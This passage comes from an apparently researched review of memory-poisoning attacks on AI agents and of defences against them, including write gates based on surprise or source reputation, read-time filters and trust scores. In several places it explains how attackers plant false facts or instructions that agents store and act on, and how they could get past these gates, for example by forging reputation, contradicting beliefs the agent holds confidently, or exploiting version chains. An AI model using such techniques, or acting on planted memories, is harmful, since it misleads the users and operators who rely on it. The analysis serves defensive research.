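HERMES was also more likely to act on what it had stored. Planted memories changed its later behaviour in 64.70% of cases, compared with 17.40% for OpenClaw. HERMES puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if it searches for one. Across both stages, about 43% of attempts succeeded on HERMES and 6% on OpenClaw.

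Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write to memory and retrieve from it more readily are easier to poison, and that the same behavior helps them with long tasks. The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison covers only two agents and one model. In several task types, the researchers also put the planted text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

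MemoryDojo compares five memory systems, which separates the effects of writing and retrieval more clearly. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, kept planted content in 98.39% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 7.76% of later tasks, about the same as with Mem0 (7.90%), which had stored far less. With A-Mem, which kept and retrieved nearly everything, the agent did so in 21.02%. Optimised text raised the rate for Mem0 to 21.02% as well, but for Graphiti only to 9.31%. In this test, limited retrieval protected the agent from optimised text better than selective writing did.

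In *Hidden in Memory*, a separate model selected memories for each request. It retrieved the false ones in 90% to 98% of cases when the request concerned a related subject, and in 3% to 18% when it didn't. Once a false memory was in the context window, agents given a related task acted as the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's introduction mistakenly presents this range as a retrieval rate. In ordinary conversations on a related subject, the false memory had an effect in 42% to 85% of cases.

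Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the agent tasks, at 60%. It resisted saving false memories far better than it resisted using them. Across all three stages, between 3.0% and 66.0% of attacks succeeded in related agent tasks, and the low end is consistent with a model that rarely stored the false memory. GhostWriter's planted memories took effect about 60% of the time on average.

Planted content can also multiply, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes a second memory of the same practice. Yang and colleagues found that, with Mem0, about 22% of the tasks that retrieved any planted content drew at least partly on memories written after the original attack. With optimised text, the share was 46%. They suggest that several matching memories may make an instruction look like an established requirement. Deleting only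 the original memory would leave the later ones in place.

### Defences and what they cost

Existing filters for prompt injection catch only some of these attacks, because they look for text that resembles a command. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, of which the best, PromptArmor, detected 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary content. It raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning brought little overall improvement.

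Developers can also tell the model not to form memories from outside documents. In *Hidden in Memory*, an automatically optimised version of this instruction cut the share of false preferences that the models stored to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. The models still saved what users directly asked them to remember. But when the researchers adapted their attack to the instruction, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi.

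Torres and colleagues point out that A-MAC was built to improve usefulness and has no means of recognising malicious content. Their own defence, AM-Sentry, adds a check before each write, at one of three levels of strictness, and an optional check at retrieval. At the lowest level, a language model simply decides whether a candidate is likely to be useful. At the middle level, it scores the candidate's utility, its trustworthiness, its origin and its type from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule makes the decision:

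usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry stores a candidate if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in it has a vulnerability of 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. A false claim about a certificate counts as a fact, so its vulnerability is 0 regardless of its origin. If the model rates the claim as essential but gives it no trust, its usefulness is 0.6 and AM-Sentry stores it.

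The rule has the same problem with a false email address for a coworker, the example Torres and colleagues use to explain GhostWriter. Because the address is contact information, its vulnerability can never exceed 0.1. The middle level therefore guards mainly against planted instructions, unless the model classifies a false fact or address as an instruction.

The strictest level uses a checklist of seven items, including the harm a memory could do, whether it contradicts other memories, and whether anyone could verify it. A memory with a high potential for harm is rejected regardless of its other scores. If a memory passes, a second model looks for signs that its text manipulated the first model. The retrieval check then removes memories that are irrelevant, that contradict trusted information, or that contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources.

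Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced GhostWriter's success while making the agents only slightly less useful. They measured usefulness by asking the agents to recall events from the simulated week and carry out tasks based on them. Some events changed during the week, such as a deadline that was extended.

A strict gate is most likely to do damage when it blocks changes like these. As with the contacts planted in OpenClaw, a genuine email about a colleague's new address can look just like a fake one and score badly on the same checklist items. If the gate blocks both, the attacker gets no messages, but the agent keeps writing to an address the colleague no longer uses.

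## Memory that stores what it failed to predict

Several memory systems store an observation because they failed to predict it. The system already has the information in an observation it predicted correctly, but a failed prediction may mean there is something to learn. For example, an agent could not have predicted a colleague's new email address from the old one. A program can calculate this kind of surprise without using a language model to rate importance.

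### Titans and its update rule

The current work starts with Titans, a model design from Google Research (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025). The design draws on the finding in psychology that people better remember events that violate their expectations.

An ordinary language model compares every token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones in its context window, which takes more and more computation as the text gets longer. Titans makes these comparisons only within a short stretch of text and adds a small neural network as long-term memory. This network stores information in its weights, which keep changing while the model runs, so there is no list of notes that a user could read or delete. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans within single long inputs, and its memory would last between sessions only if a developer saved the weights.

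For each token xₜ, the model computes a key kₜ, which the memory uses to look something up, and a value vₜ, which is the information to be found there. The memory M tries to produce the value from the key, and the loss is its squared error:

ℓₜ = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Two equations then update the memory:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

- ∇ℓₜ is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would affect the error most. It is large when the memory's answer was far off, and Behrouz and colleagues use it as their measure of surprise.
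- θₜ controls how strongly the current surprise changes the memory.
- ηₜSₜ₋₁ is momentum, the part of earlier surprise that carries over. Without it, the gradient could shrink soon after a surprising moment, and the memory would miss important text that follows.
- αₜ controls forgetting. At 0 the memory keeps everything, and at 1 it erases all earlier content.

Suppose the memory is a single number, a supplier's delivery time of 5 days, and the key is 1. If the text gives 5 days, the gradient is 0 and the memory stays the same. If the text gives 3 days, the loss is (5 − 3)² = 4 and the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With θ = 0.1, no earlier surprise and no forgetting, S is −0.4 and the memory moves to 4.6. If the next input gives 4.6 days, its gradient is 0, but with η = 0.5 the momentum is −0.2 and the memory moves to 4.4.

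Titans therefore writes a little to memory at every token, and more when the error is larger, rather than using a yes-or-no write gate. It computes θ, η and α from the token, using rules it learned in training. Whoever writes the text therefore influences the surprise, how much weight the surprise gets, and how fast older content fades.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed standard models with the same window and could find facts in inputs of more than two million tokens. Their models had only 170 million to 760 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original came without code and left several design choices open.

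*AURA* (Chen, 2026) groups Titans with the newer designs Atlas, MIRAS and LaCT as descendants of test-time training, which trains some of a model's weights on the input it is processing. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent methods that update part of the main model's weights to handle long inputs.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, apply a gate to whole inputs instead of single tokens. They measure an input's perplexity, which is high when the model gave its words a low probability on average. If the perplexity exceeds a threshold, the system updates an adapter, a small set of extra weights. More surprising inputs also count for more:

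weight = λ · e^(s − τ) if s > τ, otherwise 0

Here s is the logarithm of the perplexity, τ is the threshold and λ is a constant. An input two units above the threshold counts about 7.4 times as much as one just above it. Hu and colleagues report that this improved performance on specialist subjects by at least 20%.

### SGM and what its gate contributes

A network that keeps updating its weights gradually loses what it learned from inputs it no longer receives. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes Surprise-Gated Memory (SGM), which avoids this loss by storing separate records that later inputs don't overwrite. Mouchon built one version that classifies images and another that holds conversations.

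In the image version, a fixed encoder turns each picture into an embedding. A small predictor tries to recover the full embedding from a partly hidden view, and its error is the surprise. SGM stores the embedding only if the surprise exceeds a threshold. From time to time, a "sleep" phase replays the stored examples, old and new together, to train a simple classifier, a process Mouchon calls consolidation.

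He used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether surprise separates novel images from known ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen known one. Suppose three novel images score 9, 7 and 4, and three known ones score 5, 3 and 2. The novel image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

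SGM's AUROC was between 0.93 and 1.0, depending on how many image classes it had already learned. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a working gate still needs a threshold. SGM's F1 was 0.91 with the threshold Mouchon chose.

On a stream of 1,000 image classes, the gate halved the size of the store but did not make the classifier more accurate. SGM retained 84.2% of the oldest material when it stored only surprising examples and 83.7% when it stored everything, a difference too small to interpret from single runs. Consolidation had a much larger effect, raising retention from 65.8% to 83.5% with one encoder and from 25.9% to 77.2% with another. When the sleep phase replayed only recent material, the system forgot more than it did with no replay.

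The conversational version compares an image or a question with what it has stored. It answers firmly if the subject is familiar, hedges if it is partly familiar, and asks the user for an explanation if it is new. Its detector separated taught from untaught subjects with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the language model's stated confidence.

Mouchon taught this version fifty facts, ran the sleep phase, emptied the store of recent memories and cleared the conversation. It then answered 99.2% of questions about the facts correctly, while the same language model without the memory answered none correctly. This is good evidence that facts survive consolidation, but not that surprise selects the right ones, because in this version a call to the language model decides whether a user's message contains a fact worth keeping.

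Stored facts also take precedence over what the model learned in training. In one test, a user gave the height of Mont Blanc as 4,806 metres, and the system repeated that figure instead of the 4,810 metres the model would normally give. This lets users correct errors, but nothing in the described procedure would stop a user from teaching the system a false height. When it encounters a new subject, the system even asks for an explanation and treats the answer as authoritative.

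*Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (Mouchon and Lainault, 2026) applies the same method to tracking who is speaking in a recording. The AUROC fell to 0.866 because short voice samples are noisy. Without consolidation, the gate reduced the error rate from 22.9% to 20.8% on one set of recordings but raised it from 9.9% to 11.1% on another. With consolidation, the rates fell to 18.1% and 8.0%. The tests covered only eight recordings.

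### Surprise in robots

Robots have a practical need for a gate because they can't keep every frame they film. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, use a video model to turn the latest 64 frames into 1,024 numbers. For each number z, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its recent values. Surprise is the average distance from those means:

s = average of |z − μ| / σ

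A score of 3 means the numbers are, on average, three standard deviations from their recent means. The robot stores a short clip at each peak in the score that is high compared with its usual level. Gorlo and colleagues chose this formula to approximate Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the system's predictions.

They tested the memory by asking questions about seven long recordings, such as what colour hat the person who opened a door was wearing. All versions had a map of the robot's surroundings, and the three with clips had the same storage limit.

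| Stored clips | Correct answers | Average error in position | Average error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 41.75 m | 1.79 min |
| At fixed intervals | 76.1% | 40.34 m | 1.94 min |
| At random | 76.1% | 41.26 m | 1.97 min |
| When surprising | 79.6% | 36.57 m | 1.51 min |

More than half of the gain in correct answers came from having any clips at all. Choosing surprising clips added another 3.5 percentage points and was the only method that reduced the error in time. The robot kept 1.7% of its frames.

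Many unexpected sights make no difference to what a robot should do. AURA tries to store an observation only if it would change the next action. Its memory is a fixed-size grid of numbers occupying 4,224 bytes, with an update rule much like that of Titans. A small gating network decides at each step whether to write to it.

Chen describes the gate's signal as error in the robot's action rather than in its representation of the scene. That is true during training, when the gate learns from the difference between the robot's actions and an expert's. When the robot runs, it has no expert actions for comparison, and the surprise score fed to the gate is the memory's error in recalling the current observation, as in Titans.

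On an artificial recall task, AURA with its largest memory got every answer right while writing 9.19 times less often than a version that wrote at every step. Writing at random or at regular intervals, at a similar rate, gave about 37% correct answers, so the gate was triggering writes at useful moments. The result for AURA comes from three training runs.

The test with a large robot-control model is harder to interpret because the robot did equally well with no added memory. AURA completed 23.3% of 60 attempts with 504 writes, the same rate as without memory, while a memory that wrote at every step completed 21.7% with 3,541. The gate did no harm, but the test can't show that it kept anything useful. Chen also trained a comparison gate on prediction error instead of action error, but it stopped writing altogether, so it is still unclear whether action error is the better signal.

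### A correction and a lie in bits

The surprise of a claim in text, −log p, is easiest to read in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, so a gate with a 3-bit threshold stores any claim the system considers less likely than 1/8.

Suppose the purchasing assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to its stored belief that a supplier delivers in five days, and 0.01 to delivery in two days. A page that confirms five days carries −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the gate skips it. The gate stores a page that lists two days, which carries −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits.

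The supplier may have opened a warehouse nearby, or it may be lying. The surprise is 6.6 bits in both cases, so no threshold can distinguish them, as with novelty. To decide which figure to believe, the assistant would also need to know how often such a source is right, as in Bayesian belief updating.

The gate also admits contradictions most readily where the agent is most confident. If the assistant gives five days a probability of 0.9, all other delivery times share the remaining 0.1. Even if a single alternative had all of it, a statement of that alternative would carry 3.3 bits and pass the gate. A 3-bit gate therefore admits every contradiction of any belief held with a probability above 0.875. This is sensible when the world has changed, but it also lets an attacker get past the gate just by contradicting something the agent is sure of.

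AURA's approach might keep out false statements that don't affect what the agent does, but it would not help much against an attacker who wants to change the agent's decisions. A false food-safety certificate matters because it could change which supplier the assistant recommends.

### Noise and repetition

An attacker can raise surprise with random digits, without a believable lie. A random eight-digit number has a probability of one in a hundred million, or about 26.6 bits of surprise. The next random number is just as surprising, because the earlier ones don't help predict it.

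Gorlo and colleagues faced a harmless version of this problem. In raw video, leaves moving in the wind are always hard to predict, so a gate that used individual pixels would keep storing them. Their video model mostly ignores such detail. Ignoring unpredictable detail is harder with text, where order numbers and tracking codes look random but may be what the agent needs to keep.

Noise can fill a limited store, or displace older content in a memory made of weights, without making the agent believe anything false. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) demonstrated a similar loss in models that compress their input into a running state of fixed size. Certain short phrases permanently overwrote earlier information in that state. Ordinary Transformer models, which keep the earlier text available, did not collapse in the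 same tests. The models with a fixed-size state do not use surprise to decide what to store, so the result shows only that hostile input can erase a compressed memory.

Repetition, by contrast, makes a claim less likely to be stored. Suppose the assistant stores the false promise of two days and now gives it a probability of 0.6 and the true figure of five days 0.35. If the lie appears again, it carries only 0.7 bits and the gate skips it, so an attacker can't fill the store with copies of the same claim. But a page that gives the true figure carries only 1.5 bits, so the gate skips that too, much as a novelty gate can drop a correction. If the assistant grew more confident in the lie and gave the true figure a probability below one in eight, the gate would store the true figure when it appeared.

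Measurements confirm that surprise falls with familiarity. In Mouchon and Lainault's recordings, average surprise fell from 0.124 early in a meeting to 0.061 later, as the speakers became more familiar to the system. The robot memory behaves differently because it compares each observation only with recent ones. Gorlo and colleagues report that a surprising subject triggers storage again each time it reappears. Such a memory could therefore store a repeated lie again and again if enough time passed between repetitions.

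### A direct test of a surprise gate

No one appears to have published a test of these arguments about lies, noise and repetition on Titans, SGM, the robot memory or AURA. But Feng and colleagues attacked a system that uses Hu and colleagues' rule. They set up four small open chat models that updated an adapter after each user message. The adapter lasted only until the end of the conversation, so it was not persistent memory in the strict sense.

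The attacker could only send chat messages, and wanted the model to answer a harmful request that it should refuse. Feng and colleagues sent the same messages to each model with learning switched on and off. Learning raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points on average, and from 15% to 31% for one Llama model. Most of the increase disappeared when the models answered the hostile messages but learned from unrelated text, so the harm came largely from what the models learned from the hostile messages.

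In these tests the threshold was so low that the gate let nearly everything through. With the threshold raised to the level Hu and colleagues had recommended, the gate still skipped at most 2.0% of the hostile messages for any model, and success rates changed by no more than 4 points. The attacker did not need to make the messages unusually surprising, because nearly all of them were already above the threshold.

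Feng and colleagues also tried two ways of detecting the attack. The first checked whether the adapter had made a fixed set of harmful answers less surprising to the model. It flagged none of 100 hostile conversations with one of the models, although the attack succeeded in 73 of them. The second used a separate safety model to read each message before the chat model learned from it, and it flagged all 100 conversations before the final request. But these messages were leading up to openly harmful requests, whereas a false delivery time contains nothing unsafe for such a filter to find.

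Surprise may still be useful for deciding what to check. If an assistant is sure that delivery takes five days and then reads that it takes two, it could keep its existing note and look for confirmation elsewhere before storing the new figure. Mouchon and Lainault's system delays some uncertain decisions until consolidation, although this did not reduce its final error rate. The delay would help the purchasing assistant only if the confirmation came from a source the supplier did not control.

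## A write gate based on source reputation

A surprise gate treats an honest correction and a lie alike because it has no information about where a claim came from. Zahn and Chana's write gate, published in March 2026, uses three signals, two of which describe the source of a candidate memory rather than its text.

### The score, the archive and the version chains

The gate computes a weighted sum:

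S(m) = w₁ · reputation + w₂ · novelty + w₃ · source reliability

A candidate that reaches the threshold enters the active store, where the agent looks for answers. Any other candidate goes to an archive.

Each contributor has a reputation, so the system has to track who contributed what. In the experiments, source reliability is a label that marks each source as verified or unverified. Computing the three signals doesn't require any language model calls.

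Suppose the weights are 0.4 for reputation, 0.2 for novelty and 0.4 for a verified label, and the threshold is 0.5. The purchasing assistant finds a supplier's food-safety certificate in the public register of the body that issues it. The register has a reputation of 0.9 and a verified label, which counts as 1, and the claim has a novelty of 0.5. The total is 0.86, so the gate stores the claim. If the assistant instead finds the claim on the unknown supplier's own page, which has a reputation of 0.2 and no verified label, the total is 0.18 and the gate doesn't store it. Even a novelty of 1 would only raise the total to 0.28. But if the supplier got control of an account with the register's reputation and a verified label, the same claim would score 0.86 again.

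If the supplier later becomes a verified source, the system can score the archived claim again and promote it. Until then, the archived claim doesn't help an employee who asks about it, even if it's true. Zahn and Chana found that archiving rejected items gave the same accuracy as deleting them, as expected, because the active store is the same in both cases.

Version chains handle facts that change. When a new value replaces an old one, the system archives the old value and links the two. Zahn and Chana's example is a company whose chief executive changes from Steve Jobs to Tim Cook. They tested 50 concepts with three versions each, and the system answered every question about earlier values correctly. A system that overwrote old values answered none of them correctly. The result follows from the design, since overwriting erases the earlier values.

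A chain also lets an agent recover from an attack. If a false email address replaces a colleague's real one, the real one is still in the chain. But the agent uses the false address until somebody notices. Recovery is harder in Titans, which has no separate record to restore.

### Ten true facts among forty false ones

In the main test, Zahn and Chana mixed 10 true facts with 40 plausible false statements and had a language model answer questions from the store. The model got 13.3% right when the store held everything and 100% when the gate had filtered it. The gate admitted about 13 of the 50 items, so the model answered correctly even with roughly three false statements in the store.

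The gate's task was easy, however, because every true fact came from a verified source with a high reputation, and every distractor came from an unverified source with a low one. Zahn and Chana then tested the gate with different combinations of signals, in five runs of ten entities each (an entity is the subject of a fact).

| Signals used | Accuracy | Average number of items stored |
|---|---|---|
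| All three | 100% | 12.8 |
| Source label only | 100% | 10.0 |
| Reputation and label | 98% | 11.4 |
| Reputation and novelty | 98% | 16.4 |
| Reputation only | 94% | 12.6 |
| Novelty only | 58% | 15.8 |

Using only the source label, the gate stored ten items on average and the model answered every question correctly, so those items were almost certainly the ten true facts. Zahn and Chana acknowledge that the label matches the truth by construction. Adding the other signals let in a few false statements. Novelty, the only signal that depends on what a candidate says, reached 58% on its own, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points between runs. These results are good evidence that the gate works when its information about sources is right, but they don't measure how often that information is right in practice.

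### Filtering when writing or when reading

An agent could instead store everything and filter when somebody asks a question. Zahn and Chana tested this by having Claude Sonnet, which also wrote the answers, score each retrieved passage for relevance and correctness. They call this critic Self-RAG, after an earlier system, but they did not use that system's trained model.

With four distractors per true fact, read-time filtering reached 93.8% and the write gate reached 100%. Using both gave 93.8%, because the critic sometimes rejected correct facts. The 6.2-point gap is about one question in sixteen, and the read-time result had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better. The gap became much larger with more distractors.

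| Distractors per true fact | No filter | Read-time filter | Write gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The read-time filter failed because it judges only the passages that the search returned. If the true fact isn't among them, the filter can reject every false passage and still leave nothing to answer from. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on personal memory, formally states that reranking can never leave more relevant items than the first set of results contained. The write gate avoids the problem by keeping most distractors out of the store, where they would compete with the true fact.

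The sudden fall from 100% to 0% probably has a more specific cause, which is the limit on how many passages the critic judges. Zahn and Chana say it judges eight per question. If a true fact matches the question less closely than all its distractors do, it ranks seventh when there are six distractors and is judged, but ranks ninth when there are eight and is left out. If the order were random, a fact with eight distractors would still make the top eight in eight cases out of nine, so the collapse may depend on how the distractors were worded. Retrieving one or two more passages might have prevented it.

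Retrieving more results can recover many relevant documents that a smaller set misses. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which studies questions whose wording differs from that of the relevant documents, found 41% of the relevant mathematics documents in the top 100 results and 87% in the top 1,000. The drawback is that Zahn and Chana's critic needs one model call per passage plus one for the answer, or nine calls for eight passages, while the write gate needs only the call for the answer. The collapse to 0% may not apply to the original Self-RAG, because its model can mark documents as useless and trigger another search, as *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes.

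A system can also filter at read time, before it picks the closest passages. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) put 182,546 documents in one database, with twelve corrupted versions for every clean document, and labelled each one. When they restricted the search to clean documents, a small Llama model answered 98.6% of questions correctly, compared with 42.3% when it had no documents. The labels were perfect because the researchers had made the corruptions themselves, but Zahn and Chana's source labels were nearly perfect too. The filter needs to act before distractors can crowd out the true fact, and it can do that at read time as well as at write time.

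Zahn and Chana's comparison also changes both when the filter runs and what information it uses. The write gate used information about the source, while the critic, which ran at read time, was asked about relevance and correctness. A read-time filter can use source information too. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability value, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the questions.

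*MemPoison* tested write-time and read-time defences against actual attacks. Without any defence, planted memories changed the agents' behaviour in 62.6% of cases. Weighting retrieved memories by source reliability reduced this to 52.4%, and checking each candidate for consistency before storing it reduced it to 20.1%. When the attacker had split the falsehood across several harmless-looking memories, source weighting did better, at 17.0% compared with 22.5% for the consistency check. Such an attack needs several memories to appear together, so it can fail if the system ranks just one of them too low. Combining defences worked best overall, at 10.7%. The write-time check did not use reputation, so the result supports filtering early but provides little evidence about Zahn and Chana's signals.

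Filters also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested Mem0 on harmless conversations with a model-based filter at either write time or read time. The write-time filter blocked 0.4% of conversation turns. The read-time filter dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked, which removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A blind audit found a good reason in the text for only 2 of 50 sampled drops. Neither filter caused a measurable loss of accuracy, perhaps because many of the dropped memories were irrelevant to the question. The read-time filter rechecked a memory each time the system retrieved it and received only a short extract, without the conversation it came from. Both are general disadvantages of filtering late, although the two filters also had different prompts.

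Unlike a write gate, a read-time filter can use what the system has learned since a claim arrived, which helps when circumstances change. Zahn and Chana recommend read-time filtering when the system has no information about sources, when the store changes too quickly, or when questions are rare.

### Wikipedia, invented drug data and new papers

Zahn and Chana repeated the comparison on three larger sets of facts.

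- The Wikipedia set has 73 facts about 20 well-known countries, scientists, companies, cities and historical figures. The distractors assign one subject's facts to another or are inventions by a language model.
- The pharmacology set has 100 invented values for how strongly a drug binds to a target in the body. A program generated the values, so no model could have learned them in training.
- The research set has 51 claims from 40 papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post new work. All appeared after the model's training data ended.

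The table gives the accuracy with eight distractors per true fact.

| Facts | No filter | Read-time filter | Write gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| New research papers | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Invented pharmacology | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |

Read-time filtering did not collapse on any of these sets, and on Wikipedia it came within two points of the write gate. With four distractors per fact, the read-time filter scored slightly higher on Wikipedia in one comparison, and using both filters scored highest, at 98.2%. The earlier finding that a second filter does harm therefore didn't hold on real data.

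Zahn and Chana attribute the Wikipedia result to the model's extensive prior knowledge of famous people and places, which lets the critic recognize and reject false statements about them. This knowledge may also let the model answer correctly when the true fact is missing from the search results.

A test with no stored facts would help separate these two effects. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports one that used a small Llama model and questions about well-known subjects. The model answered 83.7% correctly from its own knowledge and 77.6% with correct retrieved passages. When given only irrelevant passages and told to answer from them, it declined in all 147 runs, although it knew most of the answers. Knowledge from training therefore helps only if the instructions let the model use it.

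That knowledge doesn't reliably protect a model from false documents either. Yang, Ma and Du tested five models and found that accuracy without documents did not predict how well a model resisted corrupted ones. The small Llama model's accuracy fell from 42.3% without documents to 27% with documents that contained false facts. But these models only had to answer questions, whereas Zahn and Chana told their critic to look for errors. Zahn and Chana's explanation is still plausible for a model that is told to look for errors and knows the subject well.

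The pharmacology result is harder to explain. With two distractors per fact and no filter, the model was right 98.6% of the time. If the store contained one true and two false values for the same drug and target, a model that had never seen any of them would have to guess, and would be right about a third of the time. Most distractors probably concerned other drugs or targets, or something else in the passages let the model identify them. If so, the test mainly measures whether distractors push the true fact out of the search results, and is less informative about false values that directly contradict it.

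The advantage lasted as the store grew. Zahn and Chana added 50 invented drug facts at a time, each with four distractors, until 2,500 items had arrived. Accuracy averaged 63.4% without the gate and 98.4% with it. By the end, the gate had stored about 496 items, 99.1% of them true.

### The Wikipedia test without the source label

In the first test, the source label matched the truth by construction, so Zahn and Chana removed it from the gate and repeated the Wikipedia test with four distractors per fact. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 96.4%. They conclude that the gate does not depend on such a signal.

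But the gate still used reputation. In the benchmark, true facts come from sources with high reputations and distractors from sources with low ones, so reputation is also linked to the truth by construction. The test therefore covers a system that has accurate reputations but no verification labels. To cover forged reputations, it would need some false claims to arrive with high reputations. Running the gate on novelty alone would have tested whether it needs source information at all, and in the first experiment that configuration reached only 58%.

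Answer accuracy is also a poor guide to what the gate let through. With the label, the store held 73 true facts and 37 false ones. Without it, the store held 72 true facts and 83 false ones, so more than half were false, but accuracy barely changed. On Wikipedia, 85.2% of answers were correct even with the unfiltered store, in which 80% of the items were false.

### When verified sources carry false facts

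Zahn and Chana tested the gate's reliance on source records more directly by giving some verified sources false facts while leaving their high reputations unchanged. They ran the test five times, with ten entities each time. The last column below is a simple estimate of accuracy if each corrupted source made only one answer wrong.

| Verified sources with false facts | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Estimate |
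|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 4.5 points | 98% |
| 5% | 78% | 16.4 points | 93% |
| 10% | 74% | 12.0 points | 88% |
| 20% | 52% | 20.5 points | 78% |
| 30% | 30% | 14.1 points | 68% |

They describe this as graceful degradation, with accuracy falling roughly linearly, by about 20 points for every 10 points of corruption. Accuracy stayed well above the model's 0% to 6% without a gate, and it did not drop to zero in one step as it had with read-time filtering. But the losses are more than twice the amount of corruption. At 5% corruption, which Zahn and Chana call realistic for curated sources, wrong answers rise from 2% to 22%.

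We can be confident that accuracy falls a long way between 0% and 30% corruption, but there is too little data to tell whether the decline is linear. With ten entities, one wrong answer changes a run's accuracy by 10 points. Given the spread between the five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the result at 5% corruption is about 20 points either side of 78%, so we can't distinguish it from the result at 10%.

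It is also unclear what 5% means with ten entities, since it amounts to half a source per run. Even if every run had rounded this up to one corrupted source, that source would account for only half of the 20-point loss. Fasolino had a similar problem. A rounding rule in an earlier version of his study always corrupted at least one passage, even in the results he published as uncorrupted. He withdrew several claims, and his new version records how many passages each run actually altered.

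The losses may be large because the corruption rate applied to the distractors, giving some of them verified labels. With four distractors per entity and a corruption rate p, the chance that none of the four gains a label is (1 − p)⁴. For the four rates in the test, this gives 81%, 66%, 41% and 24%, fairly close to the measured accuracies. This is a guess about the setup, but the arithmetic applies to any store where several sources write about the same subject, because each additional source is another chance for a trusted falsehood to get in.

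Zahn and Chana conclude that keeping source records accurate is at least as important as the gating algorithm. Their results support this conclusion more clearly than the description "graceful". They don't report how read-time filtering performs with the same corrupted sources. A critic that judges the text might catch some false claims that a reputation gate admits, at least on subjects for which it has relevant knowledge.

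### Why an attacker could do more damage

An attacker can choose which fact to falsify, whereas random errors affect important and unimportant facts alike. Suppose the purchasing assistant relies on 20 verified sources and one of them contains a false claim. If the error is random, it may concern a fax number nobody needs. An attacker, who only needs one particular answer to be wrong, would plant the false food-safety certificate because the firm is about to choose a supplier. In both cases 5% of the sources contain a false claim, and average accuracy over many questions could be the same.

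An attacker can also concentrate false claims on one question. Fasolino gave his model three passages per question and altered some of them. Of the questions the model had answered correctly before, it failed to answer 35.7% correctly when one passage was altered, 54.0% when two were and 72.0% when all three were, often because it declined to answer. If 10% of passages were false at random, all three would be false for only one question in a thousand. An attacker can try to make all three false, and can word each one to closely match the expected question.

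The random test may be harsher than a real attack in one respect, because corrupting 30% of all verified sources would be difficult. But an attacker can look for the trusted source that is easiest to write to, such as a marketplace where any seller can post. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who knew about their reliability values could also give misleading documents a high-reliability label. In their tests, misleading documents with such labels were harder to suppress than those with honest labels.

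An attacker can also exploit the version chain. If a false claim arrives from a verified source as an update, the system may archive the true value and treat the false one as current.

Zahn and Chana suggest that systems used for high-stakes decisions should check a fact by several routes, such as its version history, other records and general rules about what is likely. If each route p gives a confidence c_p, the combined confidence is:

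C = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

Three routes with a confidence of 0.9 each give a combined confidence of 0.999. In the simulation, true facts averaged 0.998 and false ones 0.35. The formula assumes that the routes fail independently. If a trade directory, a news site and a marketplace all copied the certificate claim from the supplier's press release, an error in the release would appear in all three, and the assistant should be no more confident than if it had read only the release.

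## Trust earned from past behaviour and from agreement between sources

Zahn and Chana's gate takes each source's reputation as given. Other systems infer a source's reputation from its past behaviour, or check whether several sources agree. Neither method needs an outside record of who is reliable, which suits an agent that keeps meeting new sources. But an attacker can earn trust by behaving well for a while, or make several sources agree.

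### A trust score for every writer

*SuperLocalMemory* describes an open-source memory that several AI agents share on one person's computer. The software keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent and stops an agent from writing or deleting memories when its score falls below 0.3.

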